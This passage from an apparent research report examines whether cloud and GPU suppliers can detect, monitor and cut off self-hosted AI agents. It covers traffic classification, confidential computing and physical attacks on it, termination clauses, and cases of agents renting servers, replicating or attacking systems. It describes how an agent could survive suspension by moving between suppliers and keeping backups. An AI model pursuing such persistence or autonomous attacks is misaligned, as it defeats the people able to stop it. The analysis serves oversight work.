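In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended this to teams of agents. Using only packet sizes and timing, they could identify, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. The traffic pattern depended partly on how the agents were organised. When they trained the classifier on teams in which all the agents could communicate with each other and tested it on teams with a central planner, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

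Both experiments show that encryption leaks more information than most users would expect, but neither shows that a GPU supplier could identify the agents among its customers. In the main tests, the classifiers chose from a fixed list, whereas a cloud company's traffic includes backups, websites, games and much else. Zhang and colleagues also wrote prompts designed to bring out each agent's characteristic behaviour.

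A self-hosted agent may not produce this traffic. If the agent program and the model run on the same instance, as in the "localhost" example, requests to the model never cross the supplier's network. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on office computers, lists this as a basic limit of network monitoring. It also finds that a connection to a model service doesn't show whether the program is an agent or a chat program, so its detector looks for a second sign, such as the same program running commands on the computer. A marketplace host could look for that sign inside a container, but a supplier that monitored only power and network traffic could not.

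### Telling harmful use from harmless use

None of these methods can establish what an agent's work is for. An agent that searches a company's own software for flaws and one that searches a victim's software may run the same model, use the same amount of power and work at the same pace. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concludes that this kind of misuse may not involve heavy enough use of a model for a cloud provider to notice.

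Pouryousef and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the question, because one of its six prompt categories was "adversarial requests". Using only the model's responses, their classifiers caught about 71% of the adversarial requests when tested on new prompts. About a third of the requests they labeled adversarial belonged to other categories, even though adversarial requests made up a sixth of the test set.

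The classifiers wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary requests. If traffic were more realistic, with one adversarial request in 1,000, then at the same rates the classifiers would catch 71 of the 100 adversarial requests in every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 7,200 others. About one flag in 100 would be correct. This estimate is generous, since the category contained just ten different prompts and the experiment took place in a laboratory.

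Some harm is visible from outside the rented machine, whether or not AI is involved. Cloud companies already look for traffic typical of spam, attacks that flood a website and scans for vulnerable computers, and they receive complaints from the people affected. These methods can expose an agent that attacks others conspicuously, but they would miss one that writes fraudulent messages and sends them slowly through an ordinary email service.

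### Confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing can prevent a machine's owner from reading a model's weights, prompts, answers and working memory while the model is running. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the owner's operating system and hypervisor never hold. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how recent Nvidia chips extend this protection to the GPU. The processor and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and so do GPUs that work together.

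Before sending any data, the customer can check the machine through a process called attestation. The hardware signs a record of the software it loaded, and the customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's key. On a GPU server, the main processor and the GPU each produce a record.

*πCreds* (2026), which proposes a system built on trusted hardware, notes that the protection slows many language-model workloads very little, because most of the extra work occurs when data moves between the processor and the GPU.

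Confidential computing is less widely available because it needs a suitable data-centre GPU, a suitable CPU and a supplier that has set them up together. Microsoft and Google have offered H100s in this mode, and some self-hosted agents already run inside protected hardware. An ordinary container doesn't provide this protection. The gaming cards common among hobbyist hosts don't support it either, so renters have the least access to it on the machines whose owners are hardest to vet.

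In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from encrypted memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains in general terms that an attacker with physical access places a device between the computer's memory modules and their sockets. Current processors encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way each time, and both attacks exploit this regularity. Changing it would require new hardware, which the paper does not consider realistic to wait for in 2026.

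The secrets can include the key that signs attestation records. Someone who obtained it could make an unprotected machine appear protected, and a customer would then send it data that the machine's owner could read. Because attestation of a GPU server relies partly on the main processor's record, a forged record would undermine the GPU's protection too. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

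These attacks can't be carried out over the internet, so they matter most when the customer distrusts whoever has the machine. A dishonest employee in a guarded data centre would need time alone with a server, while an independent host could have the machine at home. Confidential computing therefore protects well against remote intruders and curious administrators, but much less well against a determined owner.

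The provider still knows the account and the payments, sees which addresses the instance contacts, and can measure its power draw from outside. The provider can still switch the machine off.

### The case for more monitoring

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving cloud companies a larger role in AI oversight. It argues that governments rely too heavily on what AI developers report about themselves, and that cloud companies could act as intermediaries, as banks do against money laundering. A cloud company could secure its customers' models, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators and cut off those who break the rules.

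Heim and colleagues consider much of this feasible with data that cloud companies already have. Billing records and basic hardware readings can show roughly how much computing a customer used and whether it went on large-scale training or inference. The classification studies of 2026 largely support the claim that providers can tell training from inference. Heim and colleagues also say that, without seeing the customer's code or data, a provider can't check which data a customer used or shut down a particular model because it behaves dangerously. Their example of a dangerous model is one that spreads like a computer worm, which is close to the replicating agent that Qu and colleagues describe.

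Like Egan and Heim's identity scheme, their proposal concerns the largest AI developers, and the tradeoffs are different for small renters. A rule that covered every eight-GPU server would apply to many thousands of customers, most of them harmless, and the available signals would do little to help providers identify the harmful ones.

A supplier would learn much more by reading the contents of instances, but some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, rent a GPU to keep their records confidential. Inspection would also create new risks, since staff could misuse what they saw and intruders could steal it. On a marketplace, inspection could let a stranger who rents out a gaming PC read a customer's files.

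*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests a compromise for services where the provider runs the model. Automatic filters would check selected customers and keep records only when a very precise test indicated a particular misuse. This could work for API hosts, which already handle the text. A GPU supplier would first have to install a monitor inside the customer's system, and a customer with full control of that system could remove it.

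The evidence supports keeping records more strongly than inspecting content. Account, payment and connection records can help investigators without exposing anyone's prompts. The records have gaps because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, each company's data covers only its own customers. An agent that moved between suppliers would leave part of its history with each. Still, keeping partial records would reduce legitimate customers' privacy only slightly, while routine inspection would reduce it greatly. If a server ran only inference, someone inspecting it would still have to judge what the work was for.

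Confidential computing may eventually ease the conflict. Heim and colleagues hope customers could use it to prove specific facts about their work while keeping the rest secret. A customer might prove, for example, that a server was running an approved model with its safety filter in place. The provider would then know which software was running, but not what the agent was using it to do.

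## Contracts and termination records: how service is cut off

An operator needs the fallback only when an API host refuses service. In 2025 and 2026, API hosts did so for commercial and political reasons as well as for misuse.

### Refusals by API hosts

In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes a coding program, less than five days' notice before cutting off most of the Claude capacity it sold to the company directly. Anthropic's rival OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf looked for capacity at other companies that host Claude, and it let users connect through their own Anthropic accounts. Later that summer, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service.

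In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms based in China or another country where it doesn't sell its models. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, responded by offering Claude customers a cheap way to switch to its own API.

In January 2026, Anthropic blocked other agent programs, such as the open-source OpenCode, from using its flat-rate subscriptions, which include its own coding agent. Users could still pay by the token, and OpenAI soon let its own subscribers use OpenCode. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 after the Commerce Department's letter affected customers who had broken no rules.

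An API host can ban a customer for misuse only if it notices the misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

Windsurf and many OpenCode users turned to other hosted services rather than rented GPUs. They wanted closed models, which they couldn't have run themselves. A group banned for misuse has more reason to rent a GPU, since the next API host may ban it too, but such groups don't usually announce where they go.

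Google Cloud's terms of October 2025 treat hosted AI models and rented machines differently. Google uses automated tools to look for abuse of the models it hosts, and it may log a customer's prompts to decide whether there was a violation (Google Cloud, 2025). That clause covers only hosted models, so for rented machines Google relies on a general right to investigate suspected violations, which can include reviewing the customer's data.

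### How a rented instance ends

A rented instance can end in more ways than an API account can, and most are unrelated to what the instance is running.

| What happens | Who can act | What they must know first | What the renter loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | The company that holds the account | That the customer broke a rule, or may have | Every instance on the account, at least until an appeal succeeds |
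| Unpaid balance | The supplier's billing system | Only that the money has run out | The instance and, at some suppliers, its files |
| Expiry of the rental | The supplier or host, by not extending it | Only the date | The machine at once and the files soon after |
| Reclaiming of a spot instance | The supplier, or another renter who pays more | Nothing about the workload | Any unsaved work |
| Host goes offline | The machine's owner, or nobody if it is a fault | Nothing | The instance and any files stored only there |
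| Complaint from a victim | The company that receives it | The server's network address, the time and some evidence | The instance or the whole account |
| Legal order | A court or authority, through the supplier | Enough to identify the server or account | The instance, the account and perhaps the renter's anonymity |

An unpaid balance can end a rental even when nobody suspects the customer of anything. RunPod takes payment in advance, updates the bill every five minutes, and stops all of a customer's instances when the balance reaches zero. If an instance has no network storage attached, RunPod deletes it and the files can't be recovered. Another large marketplace also stops instances at zero, but it keeps the files and continues to charge for storage. An agent that pays its own rent could therefore lose its memory on RunPod because a payment arrived ten minutes late, but keep it on the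 other marketplace.

Google bills many customers after they use a service, and its October 2025 terms let it suspend them for any late payment. ConductAtlas (2026) detected a change in September 2026 that lets Google act before a payment is late, if the customer uses a delayed payment method and Google reasonably sees a risk of non-payment.

A rental's expiry date is at least predictable. On one large marketplace, the date is set when the rental starts, and the host can extend it but not bring it forward. The renter may have only 48 hours after that date to copy their files.

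Spot instances end with much less warning. Google Cloud allows up to 30 seconds for a shutdown but doesn't guarantee it, and other GPU suppliers have given five seconds or none. A program that is ready for the shutdown signal can usually save an agent's record in a few seconds, since 300,000 tokens is only about a megabyte of text. The model's weights don't need saving if another copy exists.

Agents can also end each other's rentals. In *If your pod disappears*, the GPU marketplace Lium warns customers that if several agents share an account, one will sooner or later delete an instance, or "pod", that another needs. Any access key on an account can delete any instance on it.

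Lium also lists the seven reasons it records when an instance closes, including that the customer deleted it, its scheduled end arrived, the balance ran out or the owner withdrew the machine. None of the seven is abuse, so these records would not show how often Lium removes a harmful customer.

### When the machine's owner wants to stop

On a marketplace, the platform can stop a rental by closing the renter's account, and the machine's owner can stop it by disconnecting the machine, though they may not know what the rental is running.

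A GPU's owner may have little contractual freedom to cut off a customer. TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) requires a host with active customers to give a month's notice before removing a server. A host can ask to leave sooner only with documented evidence of illegal activity, and even then must keep the machines available for 14 days so that TensorDock can move customers' data. The agreement also forbids hosts from looking at customers' data or instances without TensorDock's written consent. A host therefore needs evidence that it usually has no permission to collect, and may have to wait for a victim or the police to supply it.

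A host can still pull the plug and accept the penalty. For an outage of an hour or more, TensorDock charges five times the server's hourly earnings for each hour. The cost depends heavily on the machine:

one RTX 4090 at $0.48 an hour: 5 × $0.48 × 24 ≈ $58 a day
eight H100s at $3.92 an hour each: 5 × $31.36 × 24 ≈ $3,763 a day

These figures use the November median prices. A hobbyist who suspects a renter of something serious can probably afford $58, but a data centre would hesitate to pay $3,763 a day on a suspicion. TensorDock charges nothing, however, if the host's own security system detects malicious traffic and causes the disconnection. A host with automatic network filtering can therefore interrupt an attack without paying or reading any of the renter's files.

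Other marketplaces give hosts more freedom. Lium lets an owner withdraw a machine permanently with at least 48 hours' notice. If an owner forces an instance to close, Lium credits the renter.

The two largest differences for a renter are who is responsible and how much compensation is due. TensorDock rents to the customer under its own contract. RunPod describes itself as "only the venue" for Community Cloud, its service on independent hosts' machines, and takes no responsibility for what hosts do, according to ConductAtlas' *Community Cloud No-Warranty and No-Support Disclaimer* (2026). If a Community Cloud host disconnects a machine, the renter has no uptime promise to rely on.

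### What suppliers may do about abuse

Read together, two clauses in Google's terms let it choose whether to give customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy before it suspends them. One clause provides the 24 hours. The other lets Google immediately suspend anyone who breaks the contract's list of restrictions, which includes using the service in violation of the same policy. Google can also suspend immediately to protect its systems or other customers.

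ConductAtlas' *Runpod Right to Terminate Without Cause* (2026) quotes a clause that lets RunPod end a customer's access at any time, without cause, once it gives notice. If RunPod makes a mistake, its maximum liability is $100 or the customer's last six months of payments, whichever is less, according to ConductAtlas.

TensorDock can suspend or close an account, or remove data, if it suspects a violation. Its *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024) applies even if the violation was unintentional or happened without the user's permission, so an operator could not avoid suspension by showing that an agent had acted against the operator's instructions. But TensorDock accepts no duty to investigate or act, so a victim can't use the policy to force a shutdown.

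The rules mostly concern harm to other people. Google Cloud prohibits fraud, malware, spam and unauthorised access, and states that its policy applies to AI agents. TensorDock goes further and prohibits crawling or scraping any system. That could cover a harmless research agent that reads a few hundred web pages, so a strict reading would let TensorDock suspend many lawful customers. Terms this broad are weak evidence of what a supplier does in practice.

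#### Complaints and legal orders

Google Cloud has a public form for reporting suspected abuse and gives malware, phishing, cryptocurrency mining and stolen credentials as examples.

Smaller suppliers have commercial reasons to act on complaints. Advin Servers, a general server company, suspends a server if the customer doesn't answer a complaint within 24 hours. Advin leases its network addresses from other firms, which set deadlines for Advin and can suffer if Advin's customers damage the addresses' reputation. GPUhub, a GPU rental platform, reserves the right to cut a customer's internet access or end the contract if third parties complain or make claims against it.

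An agent that sent one fraudulent message every ten seconds would send 8,640 before a 24-hour deadline passed. On a marketplace, passing the complaint from the host to the platform can add to the delay.

A legal order can override all these clauses. Google may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires suspension, and the law may also forbid Google to explain why. GPUhub can close an instance if network regulators or security agencies require it. An order works only on companies that the court or agency has authority over, so stopping an agent with servers in three countries could take three separate orders.

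### How quickly suppliers have acted

In May 2026, Google Cloud mistakenly suspended Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes what followed from Railway's side and is the most precisely timed record of a cloud suspension.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 May, 22:20 | Google suspends Railway's main account |
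| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent support request |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the machines stay off |
| 23:54 | All of Railway's disks are available again |
| 20 May, 01:38 | Network traffic resumes |
| About 04:00 | Railway's main services are working |
| 07:58 | Railway closes the incident |

Railway's monitoring detected failures from 22:10, so the suspension may have begun ten minutes before the stated time. An automated action suspended many customers' accounts with immediate effect, and Google didn't contact them first.

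Google reversed the decision within seven minutes of the request, but the main services took another five and a half hours to recover because Railway and Google had to restore disks, machines and networks separately. Railway also had a Google account manager to call, whereas a hobbyist would normally have to appeal. Google answers most appeals within two business days. If the appeal fails, Google marks the suspended project for deletion after nine months, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*.

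The suspension also stopped applications that were not on Google's machines. Railway ran servers in its own data centres and at Amazon, but they depended on a Google-hosted system to direct traffic. When the saved routing information expired, the servers were still running but nobody could reach them. The persistence condition does not account for this kind of shared failure. An agent with copies at three suppliers is still exposed to it if all three copies rely on one supplier for memory or for finding each other.

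Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage. In 2018, after a customer complained of a sudden suspension, Google promised to stop automatic fraud-based suspensions for some established customers and to have a second person review most others (9to5Google, 2018). It isn't clear whether that promise covered the 2026 action, because the cause is unknown.

The Railway case is good evidence of how fast a large cloud company can cut off a customer. But Railway is not a GPU renter, and Google was not responding to a complaint, so the case is poor evidence of how fast such a company identifies customers that should be cut off.

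Research on malicious websites gives a better idea of that delay. For *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore sent detailed reports about some sites that were spreading malware and none about others. Within a day, 32% of the reported sites were clean, compared with 13% of the unreported ones. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Reports with few details made little difference.

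Many of those sites belonged to innocent owners whose servers had been hacked, and the reports went to owners as well as hosting companies. A GPU supplier could find it easier to act because it only has to switch off one customer's machine. As with those sites, though, a victim who can show exactly what a server did is probably more likely to get it stopped than one who reports only a suspicious address.

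More recent figures should come from reports required by the EU's Digital Services Act. All but small hosting companies must publish how many notices of illegal content they receive and their median time to act on them. That median covers all of a company's hosting, so it does not show how quickly the company deals with GPU renters.

### Stopping one service and resuming at another

The two parts of ease of cut-off, stopping a service and resuming elsewhere, can point in opposite directions.

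Once a provider decides to act, API hosts and GPU suppliers can cut off service about equally fast. An API host rejects the account's key, so the agent's next request fails, and a GPU supplier shuts down the instance. API hosts have an advantage before that point because they can act on the text of a request, while a GPU supplier usually has to wait for a complaint, unusual traffic or a missed payment. Even with access to the text, ending an operation can take time. Anthropic needed ten days to map one group's accounts.

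The difference is much larger when it comes to resuming:

| | Closed model at an API host | Open-weight model at an API host | Open-weight model on a rented GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator needs | Another company that hosts the same model | Another API host with the same model | Another supplier with suitable GPUs, and a copy of the weights |
| Likely time to resume | Minutes if another company will serve the operator; otherwise the operator needs a different model | Minutes | Minutes for a small model; half an hour to four hours for Kimi K3, or longer if no machine is free |

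The times assume that the operator can open an account without delay. Many API hosts accept requests in the same format, so moving an open-weight model between them can mean changing little more than an address and a key. Another API host is therefore the fastest replacement for a lost one, and usually the cheapest for a single agent. Renting a GPU is slower, but an operator can still do it if every API host refuses them.

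A compressed Qwen3.8-27B takes under three minutes to download at one gigabit per second. The download time for Kimi K3 depends mainly on connection speed, but even four hours is much less than the two business days a Google appeal may take. An operator who can afford another machine therefore has little reason to wait for the appeal to be decided. In a shortage like that of March 2026, finding an available machine could take longer than the rest of the move.

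A new account's spending limit can also slow an operator down. RunPod's default limit is $80 an hour. At the November median prices, one server for Kimi K3 costs about $74 an hour, so a second would exceed the limit. RunPod raises the limit as an account builds up a history, so it restrains an agent trying to start many copies from a new account much more than an operator replacing one machine.

The operator can easily replace the weights because they are public, but the agent's records, unfinished work and passwords exist only where the operator stored them. If the only copy was on the suspended account, the operator can have the same model running within hours, but the agent will have lost that data. An operator who kept a backup elsewhere loses little, and anyone complaining about the agent has to find its new address and complain to a new company.

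Bans on registering again address part of this problem. If RunPod suspends or terminates an account for any reason, the customer may not open another in their own name, a false name or someone else's, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Ban on Re-Registration After Termination* (2026). TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024) contains a similar ban, which TensorDock can lift in writing.

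If the supplier recognises a returning customer, such a ban lets it close the new account without waiting for fresh abuse. Recognising customers is hard for a supplier that knows them mainly by an email address and a payment method. Stronger identity checks would make the ban more effective at that company, but the ban does not apply anywhere else. If RunPod removes a customer, they can still apply to TensorDock, which would need its own reason to refuse them.

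## Reported cases of self-hosted agents renting servers

Since late 2024, developers, researchers and security companies have described several agents that rented servers, sometimes with money the agents controlled. Most of these agents still paid an API host to run their models, so they were not self-hosted in the sense used here.

The agent program and the model can run in different places. The program keeps the agent's record, sends requests and carries out commands, which a server without a GPU can do for a few dollars a month. Only the model needs a GPU. An agent that rents just the small server can move freely between server companies, but it stops working if its API host closes its account and no other host accepts it.

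| Case | What people supplied | GPU on the rented machine | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alby's OpenClaw agent, February 2026 | The first agent and its wallet software | None needed | At a hosted model service |
| Automaton, February 2026 | Starting instructions and some of the server credit | None needed | At hosted services, reached through Conway Cloud |
| Spore.fun, from December 2024 | The design, later repairs and a kill switch | Probably, in a shared cluster | On the cluster of Phala, whose team built the experiment |
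| Scan of the DN42 network, May 2026 | An Amazon access key, the task and a deadline | No sign of one | Unknown |

### Agents that rented a server but not a model

Roland Bewick, a developer at the bitcoin wallet software company Alby, experimented with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Alby (2026) announced the result as the first AI agent to start a "child" agent and pay for its own infrastructure over Lightning, a network for small, fast bitcoin payments. The agent rented a server from LNVPS and bought credits for AI models from PayPerQ. Bewick says neither purchase involved an identity check.

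If PayPerQ had closed the account, the agent would have kept its server, wallet and memory but had no model to choose its next step. It could not have looked for another model, because it needed a model to decide to look. A person, another agent or a script prepared in advance would have had to find a replacement.

Alby has a commercial interest in showing that agents need bitcoin, and its announcement is largely promotional. Its main claim is still easy to believe, because the purchases were small and both sellers take bitcoin. The case shows that an agent can pay a supplier without a bank account or card, but not that it can earn the money or run its own model.

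Conway Research's *Automaton* describes an open-source program that can support itself "without needing a human". A person gives the agent a name and starting instructions. The agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to open an account on Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service. It rents Linux virtual machines there and pays to use models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. It switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low and stops running when the balance reaches zero.

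A successful agent can rent another virtual machine, put money in a new wallet and start a child agent on that machine. This is replication on the four-level scale described earlier, but parent and child both depend on Conway Cloud. According to the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, the platform is closed-source and supplies the agents' model responses. Conway, or a fault in its systems, could therefore stop all of its agents at once. The agent program is open-source, so someone could adapt it to use other suppliers.

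Automaton's creator, Sigil Wen, was also paying at least part of the bill. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of agents were running and that each time he loaded $1,000 in server credits, they used it up within minutes. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. If there were 2,000 agents, $1,000 would be 50 cents each, so we can't tell from these figures what one agent costs. Wen was vague about which ways of earning money worked, and argued that successful agents have no reason to reveal them.

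In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis claims to be one of these agents and to have run for more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. The post gives a balance of $7.61, which would rent an H100 for less than two hours at the November median price. The agent pays to use the MiniMax M2.5 model. It has started 371 child agents as short-lived workers, all of which have stopped. The post lists several ways to earn money but no earnings, and ends with a request for tips.

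Posts like this are weak evidence because a person could have written them or told the agent what to write, and an agent can misreport its own history by mistake. The admission that the workers often fail makes this post a little more credible, but describing hardship could also help its appeal for tips.

Some users choose a hosted model even when their agent has a GPU available. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, the author used OpenClaw with a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer with its own GPU, and spent more than $400 on Claude in a week. The author had to pay by the token because Anthropic bans customers who use its subscriptions with OpenClaw. At that rate, Claude would cost about $1,700 a month, more than three times the rent of an RTX 5090. Some operators will evidently pay a lot for a better model, which they would lose if they had to self-host.

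#### The scan that cost $6,531

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the best-documented case of an agent running up a server bill at its operator's expense. The account is from the side of DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026, someone describing itself as a "friendly AI agent" asked DN42's administrators for help in joining, because its user wanted an index of the network. The operator had given the agent the task, a deadline of the following week and a key to an Amazon Web Services account, where the agent set up servers. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

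The same money would rent a server for Kimi K3 for about three and a half days at the November median price. But a network scan doesn't need a GPU, and there is no sign that the agent's model ran on Amazon's machines.

One member of DN42 at first doubted that an agent had written the request. Members later fed the agent false information and tried to trap it with "tarpits", pages meant to tie up a language model. This interference may have raised the bill for the scan. Lan Tian's account is more trustworthy than Alby's or Conway's because Lan Tian doesn't appear to be selling anything, but an outsider sees only part of how an agent works.

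This agent didn't need to earn money or pass an identity check because it was using a human's account. That also meant both the operator and Amazon could stop it. Even if neither had acted, the key was due to expire the following week.

### Spore.fun and its confidential hardware

Spore.fun comes closest to an agent that pays for the hardware its model runs on. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which provides confidential-computing hardware, launched it on 25 December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent on the social network X, examined public blockchain records and interviewed the developers twice.

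Each agent issued its own "meme coin", a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate, and promoted it on X. The proceeds paid for computing on Phala's cluster. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could start offspring with slightly different settings. An agent whose coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down.

The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but by May 2025 none of them was still running. The original had $114,072 in its wallet, which would pay for more than three years of H100 rental at the November median price if the agent could convert its holdings into dollars at their stated value. It had met the break-even condition with speculators' money rather than by selling useful work. Many agents are unlikely to succeed this way at the same time, since they would compete for the same speculators.

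The agents also needed human help. Automated traders wiped out an early generation by buying up new coins as soon as they appeared, so the developers twice changed how agents launched their coins. The developers also kept a kill switch. X limited how often the agents could post and required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools. Confidential hardware couldn't protect an agent from X or the developers.

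Hu and Rong report that the agents' language model ran inside Phala's cluster and that Phala offers GPUs with confidential computing. They don't name the model or say whether each agent had its own GPU. If the agents shared a model server that Phala operated, Phala was in effect their API host. Either way, Phala's team built the experiment and Phala supplied the computing, so Spore.fun doesn't show that an agent could move to another supplier if one refused it.

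### No documented move to rented GPUs

There appears to be no documented case of an agent that lost access to a hosted model and continued with a model on rented GPUs. In the closest case, the operator used a different API host instead.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a hacker in Zhuhai, China, whose agent had accidentally put its working files on the internet. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent looked for vulnerable servers, downloaded attack programs that other people had published and tried to use them, apparently with no human input after the initial task. Its attacks failed. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026) dates Unit 42's report to 30 July.

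OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The agent that carried out the attacks used a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own API. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so the hacker could have run one on rented GPUs, but had little reason to while DeepSeek was willing to serve the agent.

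Unit 42 infers that refusals by Western companies probably led the hacker to DeepSeek. This is plausible, but it is unclear whether OpenAI disabled the account before the DeepSeek attacks began, so the hacker may have preferred DeepSeek from the start. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks and advertises it in the report. But the case rests on the agent's logs and configuration files, which are stronger evidence than an announcement or an interview.

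Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more agents that managed servers while their model ran on an API host. A Russian espionage group used AI workflows to register internet domains and set up the hosting for its phishing emails. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its operators could replace the hosting servers easily, but the workflows ran on Claude, so Anthropic was able to disrupt them.

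The same report describes another way criminals replace a lost account. Attackers linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key costs the attacker nothing and may give access to a closed model, so for some criminals it is a more attractive fallback than a rented GPU. However, the key works only until its owner or the API host notices the theft.

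The lack of a documented move to rented GPUs is only weak evidence that nobody has made one. An API host can report what a customer did before a ban, but it usually can't see where the customer went next. A GPU supplier sees a new customer running a model, which looks much like any other inference. Criminals have good reasons to hide such a move, and even businesses have little reason to announce it. Unit 42 learned how the hacker in its case worked only because the agent made a mistake.

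Still, the known cases fit the earlier comparison, in which another API host was usually the cheaper and faster replacement. Rented GPUs should matter most to operators who are refused by every suitable API host, or expect to be, and public reports contain very little about these operators.

### What internet scans show about self-hosted models

Internet scans provide evidence that doesn't depend on self-reporting. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published *Silent Brothers* about a scan it ran with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. They searched for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting.

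Over 293 days, the scan recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that just over 30% of the servers were in China. The scan recorded 36% of the servers only once, while the 13% it recorded more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

SentinelLABS classified the servers in two ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
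| By kind of infrastructure | 32% at hyperscalers, 32% on telecom or residential networks, 16% unclassified |
| By kind of network | 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, and 19% unclassified |

Under the first method, the remaining 20% or so were in smaller clouds, universities and other categories. The two methods may disagree because a telecom company can carry traffic for offices and data centres as well as homes, so the owner of a network isn't always a reliable guide to where a server is. At least about a third of the servers were in commercial data centres, and a large but uncertain share were in homes. Servers at smaller cloud companies tended to stay online and keep their models running, while those on telecom and residential networks stored more models but ran them less often.

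Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, and 72% of the model files used 4-bit compression. At half a byte per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up 7 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Kimi K3's weights take up more than 200 times as much. The servers are evidence that people run open-weight models in many places, but few of the models on them could replace a leading closed model. The observations date from 2025, and small models have improved considerably since.

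It is hard to tell how many of the servers were supporting agents. About 48% advertised that they could call tools, which SentinelLABS interprets as a sign that people had set them up to take actions, but a server can advertise this without anyone having connected an agent to it. The scan also found 201 servers, about one in 870, with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher because the scan could read only the instructions that servers disclosed.

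NewMaxx (2026) reports a later, larger estimate from the security company Cyera, which put the number of exposed Ollama servers at roughly 300,000 in May. Cyera had just disclosed a flaw that let outsiders read the servers' memory, including access keys and other people's conversations. The two companies counted separately, so the difference between their figures is not a reliable measure of growth.

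#### What a scan misses

A scan like this finds only servers that accept requests from anyone on the internet. It would miss the earlier "localhost" example, in which the agent and the model share one rented instance and the model accepts no outside requests. It also leaves out servers running other software, such as vLLM, which operators often use on data-centre GPUs. A company with a well-configured Kimi K3 server is therefore much less likely to appear in the results than a hobbyist who changed a setting on a home computer.

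The count may also include some computers more than once, because home internet providers sometimes change a customer's network address. This could explain some of the servers that appeared only once.

The scan also can't show who owns or rents the hardware. A server at a hyperscaler may have no GPU, since Ollama can run small models on an ordinary processor. A gaming PC rented out through a marketplace would appear on a home network, even though its user is a paying customer somewhere else. The 32% at hyperscalers therefore doesn't measure how many self-hosted models run on rented GPUs, and the residential share doesn't measure how many run on hardware their operators own.

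The results do show that rented machines have an advantage for oversight. SentinelLABS points out that a cloud company can disable a server or revoke its credentials, but there may be no company that can do this for a server in someone's home. Investigators may also struggle to find out who is responsible for a home server.

SentinelLABS also warns that criminals can send work to exposed servers for free while the owners pay for the electricity, but it doesn't document particular cases. Someone who did this would be using an open-weight model without an API account or a rented GPU, so only the server's owner or its hosting or internet provider could cut them off.
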